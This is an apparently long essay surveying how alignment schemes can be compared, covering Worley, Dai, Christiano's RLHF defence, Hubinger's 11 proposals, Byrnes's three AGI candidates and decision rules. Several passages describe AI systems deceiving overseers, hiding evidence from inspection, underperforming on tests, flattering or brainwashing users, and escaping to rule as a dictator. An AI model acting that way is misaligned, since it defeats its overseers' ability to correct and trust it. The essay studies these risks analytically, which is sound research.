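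A flawed plan can also be useful to people who would never work on it. In 2022, OpenAI published its plan for alignment research, in which it hoped to use AI systems to help align other AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed with it, partly because the AI helpers would themselves be relatively unaligned. At Yudkowsky's request, their colleague Rob Bensinger still wrote a post strongly supporting OpenAI's decision to publish. He also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans, with sensitive details blurred if necessary.

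Bensinger's reason was that a plan makes an organization state its crucial assumptions in one place. People can then notice when the assumptions are inconsistent, and the organization can see what has to change when it learns something new. Companies might also compete to have the most reasonable plan. Bensinger asked readers to write their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs, hoping to make theirs unnecessary.

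Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. A reader thought this might be wrong and that Bensinger should have asked the companies before posting. Either way, the argument for publishing a plan holds even if the plan is not good, as long as somebody criticizes it and the company is willing to change it.

### The case for ruling schemes out early

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argued for much more caution. He expects AGI to end in either enormous success or catastrophe, with little in between. A false positive, accepting a scheme that will fail, could therefore lead to the accidental creation of unsafe AGI and an astronomical loss. A false negative, rejecting a scheme that would have worked, only delays the benefits of safe AGI. He concludes that, other things being equal, researchers should accept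 more false negatives to have fewer false positives.

Let F be the cost of a false positive and N the cost of a false negative. If a scheme has a chance p of working, the expected loss from accepting it is (1 − p)F and the expected loss from rejecting it is pN. Accepting it is better only if

p > F / (F + N).

If a false positive costs 99 times as much as a false negative, the scheme needs a better than 99% chance of working.

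Worley applied the principle to the assumptions behind alignment schemes. He asked, for example, whether an AGI's designers should assume that moral facts exist. If they did and were wrong, the AGI might search for moral facts that don't exist, then override people's wishes in favour of an arbitrary rule. If they assumed there were none and were wrong, it could still pick up some of the moral truth indirectly by learning what people value. Worley preferred to remain undecided, which avoids depending on either answer.

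He later used the same method to rank three broad approaches to alignment by their risk of false positives:

1. He considered *ambitious value learning* the safest. The AI works out what people care about by observing them and then acts on it.
2. *Iterated distillation and amplification* came next. People work together with an AI, developers train a new AI to match what the people and the AI can do together, and the cycle repeats.
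3. He thought *normative embedded agency* was the riskiest. Developers build in rules for making decisions that are supposed to keep the system aligned.

Worley reasoned that iterated distillation and amplification has all the risks of value learning, because the AI must still infer what people care about, and adds the risk that something else will shape the system as it becomes more capable. He ranked built-in decision rules last because developers would have to make a long chain of correct predictions in advance, while the iterative approach lets them stop and check. But he did not consider those checks when he compared the iterative approach with value learning. If they catch enough errors, the iterative approach could be safer even though it has more ways to fail. Worley admitted that the analysis was not very specific and that his version of built-in decision rules was something of a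 straw man. His main aim was to demonstrate the method.

The argument has a larger gap when applied to research. Worley describes a false positive in his abstract as *pursuing* a research programme that will unexpectedly fail, but in his introduction as *believing* that a scheme will work when it won't. The astronomical loss follows when somebody builds an AGI because of the false belief, whereas a team that studies a scheme for a year and then abandons it has mostly lost a year of work.

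The same inequality gives a much lower threshold for research. Suppose a working scheme is worth 50 times as much as the year it takes to investigate one. F is then a fiftieth of N, and the team should investigate any scheme with a better than 2% chance of working, provided the team has no better use for the year and the research does no harm. If people required as much confidence to research a scheme as they should to rely on one, they would do almost no research.

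Even when deciding whether to rely on a scheme, Worley's argument depends on what would happen if the scheme were rejected. Rejecting a scheme that works does no harm beyond delay if nobody builds an unsafe AGI in the meantime. If a competitor is about to build AGI with a worse scheme, or with none, wrongly rejecting the scheme could do as much harm as wrongly accepting one.

Worley also found a case in which caution went too far. He recommended assuming that AGI will have a mind, although assuming that it has no conscious mind looks safer, because schemes designed on that assumption should work whether or not it has one. He argued that these schemes are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is supposed to measure once people optimize for it. Assuming that AGI has no conscious mind might therefore exclude every scheme that could work.

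### How research can do harm

Worley's warning applies to research when work on a scheme makes people more likely to rely on it. Herd worried about this when he hesitated to publish his promising plans. In the example above, scheme A has a 90% chance of failing. Suppose that if it does fail, there is a 2% chance that a company will trust it anyway because a respected team has spent a year on it, and that this will raise the risk of catastrophe by 30 points above the baseline. The expected harm is

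0.9 × 0.02 × 30 = 0.54 points,

which is more than the 0.5 points that scheme A was worth before counting its lessons.

Research can also prevent false assurance. If developers are going to use a scheme regardless of what researchers do, a year spent finding its flaws may stop them from trusting it, and H could then be negative. The effect depends largely on how the team presents its results and whether anyone pays it to find problems.

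Another possible harm is that a popular scheme crowds out neglected ones. It attracts people and money that might have gone to them, and new researchers learn to see the problem in its terms. A team comparing two projects for itself already takes this loss into account, but the loss is easier to miss when the team's choice influences what others work on.

Finally, alignment research can speed up AI progress, because a system that does what people want is easier to sell. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Wei Dai (2025) extended this worry to research that does not make AI more capable. A safety problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to deploy a system while the problem appears unsolved. An *illegible* problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may deploy a system without solving it.

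Dai concluded that solving a highly legible problem may do no good, or even do harm. The leaders would have waited for a solution before deploying, so solving the problem brings deployment forward and leaves researchers less time for the illegible problems. He thought the most valuable work was to make illegible problems legible, which could be almost as good as solving them. His list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if they are going to help with safety research. He felt some hopelessness about whether the relevant people would ever understand all the problems on it.

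The argument depends on how leaders actually behave. Suppose that a legible problem would add 4 points of risk if they deployed a system without solving it. If they would have waited, solving the problem brings deployment forward and adds 2 points, because there is less time for other problems. When d is the chance that they would have deployed anyway, solving the problem reduces risk by

4d − 2(1 − d) = 6d − 2 points.

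The work is worthwhile if d is greater than a third. One reader of Dai's post thought that competition would lead companies to deploy a system even if they could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. That would be a good reason to solve legible problems, but it would also make Dai's preferred work less useful, since explaining a danger to leaders accomplishes little if they ignore dangers they already understand.

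Another reader was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid making something better because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable also relies on other people's bad decisions. He also thinks that once researchers have made a problem legible, further work on it can turn from helpful to harmful, so they should be ready to move on.

### The dispute over RLHF

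Dai suspected that people had already made a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict their judgments, and those predictions become the reward for training the first model. Researchers developed RLHF as a step towards alignment, and it became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. This history makes it the best available test of whether a flawed scheme was worth researching.

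Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, did not think it would solve alignment. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that since 2015 he had expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. A system might also behave well until it is able to overpower its overseers and then turn on them too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was more interested in methods that might overcome these problems, such as iterated amplification and debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human ratings was impractical, so they were not interested in what would go wrong afterwards.

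The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Geoffrey Irving's team completed its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use. Some members began applying it to products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Christiano published his defence that month.

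One argument for researching a flawed scheme is that it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solution. Warnings that RLHF would fail in some exotic way don't convince people when nobody has tried it. Building it lets researchers check their predictions about failure, and methods like debate need the same technical ingredients. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes an anecdote about one failure researchers can learn from. OpenAI trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and it began describing a wedding party whatever the prompt.

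Christiano also answered four objections:

- **RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up dangerous progress.** He thought that imitating good human answers worked nearly as well and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that slower progress now would partly lead to faster and more abrupt progress later.
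- **RLHF hides problems without fixing them.** He replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that developers would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes.
- **RLHF is less safe than training a model only to imitate people.** He thought that this was probably false for models of equal usefulness, but he was uncertain.
- **The whole approach is impractical, so a first step in its direction is worthless.** He agreed that this would be a powerful objection if it were true, because most of the benefits would disappear. But he thought that existing arguments made deceptive behaviour plausible without making it 90% likely.

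Critics concentrated on the first objection. In the comments, one of them estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional AI investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought the convenient chat interface mattered more, and that OpenAI could have had similar success with ordinary training on good dialogues. But he found the figure acceptable when the critic explained that he meant $10 billion out of a total of $200 to $500 billion. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected a race between Google and Microsoft.

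Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon provided some evidence, though it was hard to interpret. Sydney behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. He relied on another person's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF had been commercially important after all. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Sydney did.

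The critic also pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's team did little good by developing it, as well as little harm. Christiano can't use this defence to discount the harm and still count the benefits in full. The team brought RLHF forward, so the research was worthwhile if the extra time helped safety more than it helped commerce.

Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up research did not work well at the scale of GPT-3, so researchers could have worked on other things until somebody else developed RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of the RLHF work. He still thought the research had been valuable, but the head start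 had helped less than he planned.

The known flaws of RLHF were a poor reason not to study it, because Christiano had a definite account of what researchers would learn from it and what it would lead to, which most flawed schemes lack. The better criticisms concern its timing and side effects, though nobody has measured the side effects well enough to say whether they outweighed the benefits.

By mid-2023, developers were using RLHF to train leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude. That year, the post *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* repeated Christiano's description of it as a "basic solution" and called for companies to disclose more about how they used it, so that others could track its problems. Two years later, a commenter on Dai's argument still gave RLHF as the main example of progress on legible problems that makes illegible ones worse. Dai accepted that RLHF might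 be a necessary step towards solving harder problems, but asked whether Christiano should have looked for even less legible problems, whose solutions would not have given companies a better product.

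## Criteria for comparing schemes

Deciding whether Christiano should have worked on something other than RLHF requires criteria for comparing schemes. Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested four in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* and applied them to 11 plans for building safe AI with the machine learning methods of the time. He thought earlier researchers had mostly studied one proposal at a time and had focused on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment.

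Evan Hubinger's "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI" uses four criteria: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. The last two split up the vaguer idea of competitiveness. A proposal has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system, assuming the method works, could do the jobs people want AGI to do. Both concern the safety tax, the disadvantage developers accept by using a safer method, which may arise during training or later, when the system turns out to be less useful.

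Hubinger considered all four criteria necessary. He used the proposal to do nothing to show why safety alone was not enough. Doing nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe, but he called it unacceptable because it leaves the world at the baseline. He wanted a safe system to reduce the overall risk as well, which it could do by showing other developers how to build safe AI, helping with later alignment research, or giving its owners a decisive advantage that they could use to make the world safer.

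Besides doing nothing, the alternatives to the 11 proposals include plans that don't involve building advanced AI with machine learning. Hubinger deliberately left such plans out of his survey, though he mentioned three: finding a different and safer kind of AI, gaining a decisive advantage from some other technology, and persuading the whole world not to build advanced AI. Leaving them out is reasonable in a survey of training methods, but anyone using the survey to decide what to do would have to consider them too.

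### Amplification and debate under the four criteria

In Hubinger's version of *iterated amplification*, developers repeatedly train a model M to imitate Amp(M), his notation for a person answering questions with M's help. Whenever they update the model the person consults, the person uses it to inspect M for deception and other dangerous behaviour.

In his version of *debate*, a model argues against a copy of itself. Each debater can cross-examine earlier versions of its opponent and use interpretability tools to look inside it. A debater can win by showing the human judge evidence that its opponent has bad intentions.

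**Outer alignment.** With unlimited data, computing power and training time, amplification would produce a model that behaves like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. The training objective is therefore good if the tree would give good answers. Hubinger thought it helped that people do all the thinking in the tree and developers control their instructions, although those people might still follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose. Debate's objective is good only if honest and helpful arguments are the most likely to win. Hubinger considered this very uncertain, since a true position may be harder to defend than a false one if the argument for it has more parts. He hoped cross-examination would help.

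One reader doubted that perfect performance was the right thing to examine. The perfect strategy for any real-world objective is arguably to tamper with whatever computes the score. An actual system may never come close to that strategy, in which case the strategy does not matter much.

**Inner alignment.** Amplification depends on catching deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model may start to hide the evidence. The overseer is always at least as strong as the models that M learned to imitate. But M could surpass those models by finding a more compact way to do the same things, and deception may be easier to hide than to find. Hubinger suggested checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as whether the model chooses its answers by a fixed standard and ignores their consequences.

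Debate makes such a check harder to design. The second debater has to defend a position it thinks is less likely to win, and may have to argue for things it does not believe, so developers can't simply forbid all deception. They also need to teach the debaters to recognize a deceptive opponent, which seems to require examples of the deceptive models they are trying not to create.

**Training competitiveness.** Hubinger expected imitating human language to be an efficient way to train a model to make decisions, but not to train one for fine motor control. Amplification could still be too slow if models kept failing the inspections. Debate resembles the self-play that produced strong players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, which is encouraging, but a computer can score those games, whereas debate relies on a human judge. Developers could train another model to predict the judge's decisions, although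 this might create new safety problems.

**Performance competitiveness.** Amplification works only on problems that people can break down into easier ones. If some problems need insight that no tree of people working on subproblems can reproduce, the system will not solve them.

A mathematical result favours debate. Suppose the judge can do only computations whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other can still convince this judge of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Similar results for two of the other proposals extend only to NP, a class of problems whose solutions are much quicker to check. But Hubinger pointed out that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical difference might be very small.

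On these arguments, debate has the stronger theoretical case on performance, but its inner alignment looks harder to secure. Hubinger did not score the proposals or name a winner. In most of his 44 judgments (11 proposals under four criteria), he described what a proposal's success would depend on, and in 2020 almost nobody knew whether those conditions would hold. Researchers have since run experiments on debate. The comparison was useful for guiding research because it identified what was still unknown, but developers could not use it to choose a proposal.

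### A space of designs

A follow-up post questioned why Hubinger had chosen these 11 proposals, since anyone could produce many more by recombining their parts. Seven of them combine a method for helping people supervise a more capable model with one for catching bad behaviour. The supervision methods also share a pattern, in which developers use Amp(M) to train the next model. The new model can learn to imitate Amp(M), win its approval, earn a reward that Amp(M) specifies, or beat it in a debate. A commenter objected that in debate the model argues against itself. The poster accepted that description too, but wanted to emphasize the similarities.

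The post placed the proposals along six dimensions:

1. how much good human supervision they need;
2. how far they rely on a particular structure, such as a tree of models working on subtasks;
3. how much the AI systems compete during training;
4. how much they use natural language;
5. how much they depend on interpretability;
6. how much depends on the training environment or data.

A proposal's place on the first dimension depends on what the supervisor must be able to do. If the model learns by imitation, the supervisor has to find a good action at every step. If it learns from approval, the supervisor only has to recognize a good action, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the supervisor only has to recognize a good outcome.

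This weakens the argument for accepting a scheme because nothing better is known. If people can easily describe new combinations that nobody has examined, the lack of a known scheme with fewer flaws is poor evidence about what a search would find. For example, one of Hubinger's proposals is an AI that learns science and engineering but very little about people. The post suggested adding competition between AI systems to it, perhaps modelled on the way scientists challenge each other's work.

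Easily described combinations may also be too vague to assess. Under a later method, the proposer specifies what kind of model the training should produce and why it would produce that kind and not another. Someone who applied this method to Hubinger's proposal to train AI in environments that reward cooperation found that the proposal didn't describe an internal algorithm that would stay cooperative outside training.

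The follow-up post expressed reservations about ranking proposals by their overall chance of working, because too much is unknown about how AGI will develop. It recommended estimating separately how much a proposal would help under particular assumptions about AGI and its dangers, and how likely those assumptions are to be true. Researchers could then specialize in one possible future without claiming that it is the most likely.

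### Byrnes's three sets of constraints

Hubinger compared ways of training an AI system. On 8 July 2026 Byrnes published a comparison of the goals and motives that developers might try to give one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he assumes a very specific emergency. One group has already built a brain-like AGI that is callously indifferent to people, and its programmers know this and ask him what to do. He then makes several further assumptions:

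- Other groups will probably build the same thing within a year or two, and quite possibly within months.
- It needs so little computing power that governments would find it extraordinarily difficult to track who is training one.
- Attempts to stop AI development have failed, and so have other ways out, such as improving human intelligence.
- The world is otherwise much as it is today, and a superintelligence could take it over if it wanted to.

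Byrnes expects this scenario to end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" rather than "super-doomed". He judges each plan by three sets of constraints.

The *technical* constraints concern whether anyone can write code that gives the AGI the intended motives. The *strategic* constraints require the plan to end, within months, the period in which somebody else could build a misaligned superintelligence and wipe out humanity. Byrnes dismisses any plan that does not do this as irrelevant to the problem. If the first group uses its AGI safely to cure cancer, he moves on to the second group's AGI, and so on. Eventually somebody either loses control of an AGI or uses one to remove the danger, and he wants to discuss that case.

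The last set is *ethical, societal and buy-in* constraints, which require that people be willing to carry out the plan. Byrnes fears that protecting the world quickly will require something drastic and unpalatable, and that people will prefer wishful thinking. He also expects that the programmers will not take the risk of extinction seriously.

### An adviser, an autonomous agent and an assistant

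Byrnes's favourite candidate is an AGI that studies the strategic situation and tells people what it finds. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website and would care more about getting the answer right than about pleasing anyone.

The plan is to ask an AGI for advice, but its proposer has only a vague idea of how to build such an AGI. People who hate being confused and enjoy understanding things sometimes come to take pride in being honest and clear with others, and he thinks an AGI with similar drives might do the same. The plan does well on buy-in because asking for advice is not objectionable, and even people who think the risk of extinction is silly might agree to it.

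Its weakness is strategic. If the AGI concludes that only an unpleasant measure will protect the world, Byrnes does not particularly expect people to believe it, let alone act. The AGI might gain credibility by being right about mathematics or forecasting. It might also be extremely persuasive, but that would be dangerous if its advice were bad. Byrnes adds that the AGI may be wrong, fail to find an answer, or need to do dangerous research to understand the dangers. It also has to care about the future enough to work on the right problems, but not so much that it escapes and takes over.

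The second candidate starts with the same investigation and then solves the problem by itself. Byrnes is fairly confident that a competent AGI of this kind could prevent anyone else from building a rogue superintelligence, so it is better than the adviser on strategy. But it is harder to build safely. Developing new technologies and perhaps improving itself would take it further from its training conditions. It would also decide what kind of future to create, so its idea of what is good would have to be much more accurate than the adviser's.

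Byrnes thinks people may well accept a plan to build "an AGI that wants a great future". He also expects the resulting AGI to escape human control and make itself a global dictator, though he hopes a benevolent one. He notes that the programmers could support the plan without expecting this. The plan therefore scores well on buy-in partly because its supporters misunderstand it, which hardly counts in its favour ethically. Byrnes treats ethics and buy-in as one set of constraints, but they conflict in this case and would be better judged separately.

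On balance, he prefers the adviser. He adds that an adviser might decide to act on its own instead of advising, and people would then have the autonomous AGI anyway.

The third candidate is a corrigible assistant that helps people with whatever they are already doing. Byrnes imagines a debate about it between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that most people are not trying to protect the world from superintelligence, so helping them will not protect it. The optimist replies that some people are, and that many more will join them once brain-like AGI exists.

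Byrnes sees a larger problem in the assistant's motives. An assistant that wants immediate approval will flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them. One that wants to see itself as helpful in the ordinary sense will also flatter them, because most people don't consider it helpful to keep pressing a disagreement. If it wants to be the sort of helper who does keep pressing, it is no different from the adviser. The optimist suggests giving a flattering assistant only tasks that people can check, but the pessimist doubts that any such task would meet the strategic constraints.

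Byrnes concludes that the assistant is "strictly worse and harder" than the adviser. He gives reasons on strategy and technical difficulty but does not compare the two on buy-in. The assistant might well do better on buy-in, since companies already sell AI assistants and customers like them. If so, the assistant is not worse in every respect, but his decision would not change, because he considers a plan that fails the strategic constraints irrelevant however popular it is.

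#### A disputed candidate

A reader proposed another candidate, a strongly risk-averse AGI. It would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, so people could pay it to do honest work. The reader thought this plan met the technical and strategic constraints and was about as likely as any other to win acceptance.

Byrnes disagreed about strategy. Suppose a company has such an AGI and asks it how to stop another company from releasing a rogue superintelligence. If the company pays for a plan that sounds good, the AGI will produce one, whether or not it would work. The company can't threaten to withhold payment if the plan fails, because by then everyone will be dead.

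He illustrated the difficulty with three options for the AGI. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of ruling the universe and a 50% chance of catastrophe without payment. It can flatter the company and collect $500, but catastrophe will follow. Or it can give honest advice, in which case it is paid and catastrophe is averted if people accept the advice, but catastrophe follows and it is paid nothing if they don't. However much the AGI dislikes risk, honest advice is worse for it than rebellion unless people are more than 50% likely to accept the advice. Making it care more about the certain $500 discourages rebellion but encourages flattery.

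The reader disputed these numbers, arguing that the training was cheap enough for every company to adopt, so no rogue would appear. That reply changes the scenario, since Byrnes assumes that nobody can rely on the other groups. The two agreed on the criteria but scored the same candidate very differently.

### What Byrnes's ranking depends on

Byrnes says his discussion is moot if his assumptions do not hold. The most important assumption is the deadline. If the other groups were ten years behind, developers would have time to use a modest AGI for ordinary research, and curing cancer would become relevant. If training needed huge data centres that governments could monitor, a treaty might be possible. An AGI that only alerted the world to the danger would then be valuable. Byrnes rejects that option because it comes too late in his scenario.

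The choice between the adviser and the autonomous AGI depends on whether people would act on the adviser's warnings. If they would, the adviser loses its main disadvantage. If they would certainly ignore the warnings, the adviser achieves nothing and the autonomous AGI is the better gamble, at least for someone who accepts that the AGI will probably rule the world.

### From several scores to one choice

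Even when people agree on every score, they still need a rule for turning the scores into a decision. There are four simple ones.

*Dominance* removes a scheme if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. *Minimum scores* rule out any scheme that falls below a set level on any criterion. *Strict priority* picks the scheme with the best score on the most important criterion and uses the next criterion only to break ties. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by the importance of its criterion, adds the results, and picks the scheme with the largest total.

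The rules can disagree. Here are four invented schemes, with scores out of 10:

| Scheme | Technical | Strategic | Buy-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Green | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Blue | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Grey | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

Green dominates Grey because the two are equal except on strategy, where Green is better. None of Green, Red and Blue dominates another. Red wins if the criteria are ranked in strict priority with the technical criterion first. Green wins if schemes must score at least 5 on every criterion, because it is the only one that does. Blue wins if the scores are added with equal weights, because it has the highest total.

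Dominance is the safest of these rules because it doesn't require deciding which criterion matters most, but it rarely narrows the choice to one scheme. The other rules have more serious faults. Under strict priority, for example, a scheme with a technical score of 9.0 beats one with 8.9 even if the second is far better on every other criterion, which makes little sense when the scores are guesses.

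The outcome of a weighted sum depends on the weights, which people can adjust until their favourite scheme wins. If the technical criterion counts three times as much as each of the others, Red beats Blue by 34 to 30. With weights of 1, 2 and 5 for the technical, strategic and buy-in criteria, Green wins with 40, against 39 for Blue and 38 for Red.

The advantage of minimum scores over the other rules is that they can rule out every scheme, and a minimum of 6 rules out all four. This is sensible when deciding whether to rely on any of them, because the answer can be "none". But a minimum score doesn't help people who must pick a scheme in an emergency, and it is too strict for choosing which schemes to research, since research may raise a scheme's scores.

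Adding scores also works badly when every criterion is necessary, as Hubinger considered his to be. A scheme with scores of 10, 10 and 0 would have a higher total than any in the table, but it would be useless if the zero meant that nobody could build it. When each score reflects the chance of meeting one criterion, given that the scheme meets the earlier ones, multiplying the chances gives the scheme's overall chance of success. If the scores in the table are read this way, Blue's overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 16%, compared with about 13% for Green and 9% for Red.

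Byrnes uses several of these rules without naming them. He argues from dominance when he calls one option strictly worse than another, and he describes the strategic constraints as a minimum that every plan must meet. But he expects the autonomous AGI to meet that minimum and fears the adviser will not, so if he applied it strictly, he would have to prefer the autonomous AGI. His preference for the adviser makes more sense if he is weighing chances of success.

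Suppose, using invented figures, that the adviser has a 20% chance of having the right motives and, if it does, a 30% chance of persuading people to protect themselves. Its overall chance of success is 6%. Suppose also that the autonomous AGI has only a 5% chance of having the right motives but would then succeed 90% of the time, for an overall chance of 4.5%. The adviser is the better choice. But if its chance of persuading people falls to 20%, its overall chance falls to 4% and the autonomous AGI becomes the better choice. Byrnes gives no figures and would probably distrust any this precise, so his preference for the adviser can only be tentative.

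Multiplying probabilities leaves out how bad each failure would be. An honest adviser that people ignore leaves the world at the baseline, while a misaligned autonomous AGI takes over the world. In Byrnes's scenario, the baseline is already close to certain extinction, so the two failures are about equally bad. If the baseline were better, the difference between them could easily make the adviser the better choice.

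### Different threats and different meanings of "alignment"

Hubinger and Byrnes both worry mainly about powerful AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Other researchers use the word "alignment" for other problems, and they would fill in the scores differently. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that the word covers several technical aims that can conflict. They describe three:

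- *Task reliability* means that an AI system does what its developers or users want it to do. A chatbot that invents facts is misaligned in this sense.
- *Social judiciousness* means that AI systems, in the settings where people use them, do not create or worsen harmful trends in society. A system that recommends videos may get all the clicks its designers wanted and still be misaligned in this sense, because it makes people addicted or polarized.
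- *Takeover avoidance* means that a highly capable future AI does not pursue harmful goals of its own and escape human control.

The aims differ partly because they respond to different threat models. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by incompetent AI from harms caused by AI that is competent and misdirected. Takeover always belongs to the second group. Social harms can belong to either group. The first includes damage from a policing tool whose bias makes it bad at its job, and the second includes damage from an effective propaganda tool.

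The main example is work to stop language models from inventing facts. It makes models more reliable at their tasks, and society benefits when models spread less misinformation. But the same work could make a model better informed about its own situation, and a model with bad goals could use that knowledge to deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on their tests. For takeover avoidance, the improvement may therefore be undesirable unless developers add specific safeguards.

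A different conflict arises because checking that a model does a task well is easier than checking that it does nothing harmful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for example, invented facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5, even though developers had been improving such models' mathematics scores. Similarly, developers can train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable. That succeeds by the standard of task reliability, but the model may learn to hide its intentions rather than change them.

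Jha and colleagues argue that even methods shared by the three aims require choices, in response to the objection that the aims seldom conflict in practice. They accept that some work serves more than one aim. Removing harmful material from training data, for example, may make models both less biased and less dangerous without making them much less useful. But independent auditors can test a model for demographic bias or for the ability to copy itself without human help, so a regulator who asks only for an "alignment" audit may get the wrong test.

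The paper argues from concepts and examples and does not measure how often the aims conflict or by how much. It proposes measuring how much models improve at scheming as a result of work that makes them invent fewer facts. If the effect is tiny, developers can mostly ignore this conflict. The paper is more convincing when it argues that a comparison should state which aim it serves, because one example of a conflict is enough to show that no single ranking is right for every aim.

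Byrnes's three candidates illustrate this. He ranks the assistant below the adviser, but someone who uses "alignment" to mean task reliability would clearly rank the assistant first, since its whole purpose is to do what people ask. Someone concerned with social judiciousness might object most to the autonomous AGI, which would impose its own idea of a good future on everyone. Even people concerned with takeover could disagree about the autonomous AGI, because some might reject any AI that seizes control and others only one that does so in pursuit of harmful goals.

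Some of these disagreements are about facts. Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority mostly do so because they find it implausible. For disagreements of this kind, the two separate estimates recommended in the follow-up to Hubinger's survey are useful. Suppose that one scheme makes models more accurate. It prevents 6 units of harm if incompetence turns out to be the real danger and adds 2 units if takeover does. Another scheme makes models easier to monitor. It prevents 1 unit in the first case and 5 in the second. If q is the chance that takeover is the real danger, the expected benefits are

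Accuracy: 6(1 − q) − 2q = 6 − 8q

Monitoring: 1(1 − q) + 5q = 1 + 4q.

Monitoring is better if q is greater than 5/12, or about 42%. Two researchers who agree on every other number can therefore choose different schemes if one puts the chance that takeover is the real danger at 30% and the other puts it at 60%. Evidence about AI systems could bring their estimates closer together.

Evidence helps less when researchers disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to correct its users' political opinions. One researcher may call this a success because the chatbot does what its developers intended, while another may call it a dangerous concentration of power. They will write different numbers in the table even if they make the same predictions about the chatbot's behavior.

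## Which flaws rule a scheme out

Scoring a scheme means treating every flaw as a matter of degree. Critics often make the stronger claim that a flaw rules a scheme out altogether. Whether they are right depends on how the flaw affects the choice between candidates.

A flaw is no reason to rule out a scheme if every rival has it and it is about equally serious in all of them. One way to test for this is to replace the scheme with each rival in turn and see whether the problem goes away. For example, nobody can prove that any scheme using today's machine learning is safe, so the lack of a proof is no reason to prefer one of these schemes to another. Two schemes may both need interpretability tools, but this is a more serious flaw in a scheme that needs them to catch every possible deception than in one that needs them to find a single concept.

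A flaw is repairable if somebody can describe a change that removes it without making the scheme too expensive or creating an equally bad problem. In Byrnes's mediocre plan, for example, developers could fix the problem of neglected batteries by letting the system's old desires fade gradually. A flaw does not count as repairable if people only hope that someone will think of a repair.

Other flaws are fatal only under some assumptions. The test is to state the assumption and check whether the scheme could work if it were false. Byrnes's truth-seeking adviser, for example, achieves nothing if people ignore its warnings, but it could succeed if they listen. A flaw like this lowers a scheme's chance of success without ruling the scheme out. Suppose a scheme is certain to fail if an assumption is true and works half the time if it is false. If the assumption has a 30% chance of being true, the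 scheme's overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. That is better than a rival with a 25% chance whether or not the assumption is true.

Finally, a flaw is fatal under all assumptions about AI if the scheme's own description implies that the scheme will fail. For example, a scheme fails if its only safeguard is to switch a system off after it has caused a catastrophe, because a scheme has to prevent the catastrophe. Only a flaw of this type rules a scheme out by itself. Published proposals seldom have one so obvious, and most flaws that critics call fatal depend on an assumption about how AI will work.

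### The dispute over LeCun's architecture

In 2022 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, outlined an AI architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Like Byrnes's brain-like AGI, the system learns a model of the world and uses it to choose plans. A module called the Intrinsic Cost measures the system's discomfort as a single number, which the system tries to keep low over the long run. Developers hard-wire this module so that training can't change it. Another component, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. LeCun suggested giving the Intrinsic Cost drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure in people's company, praise and joy. He presented the architecture as a path towards AI that people could control and that would have something like empathy.

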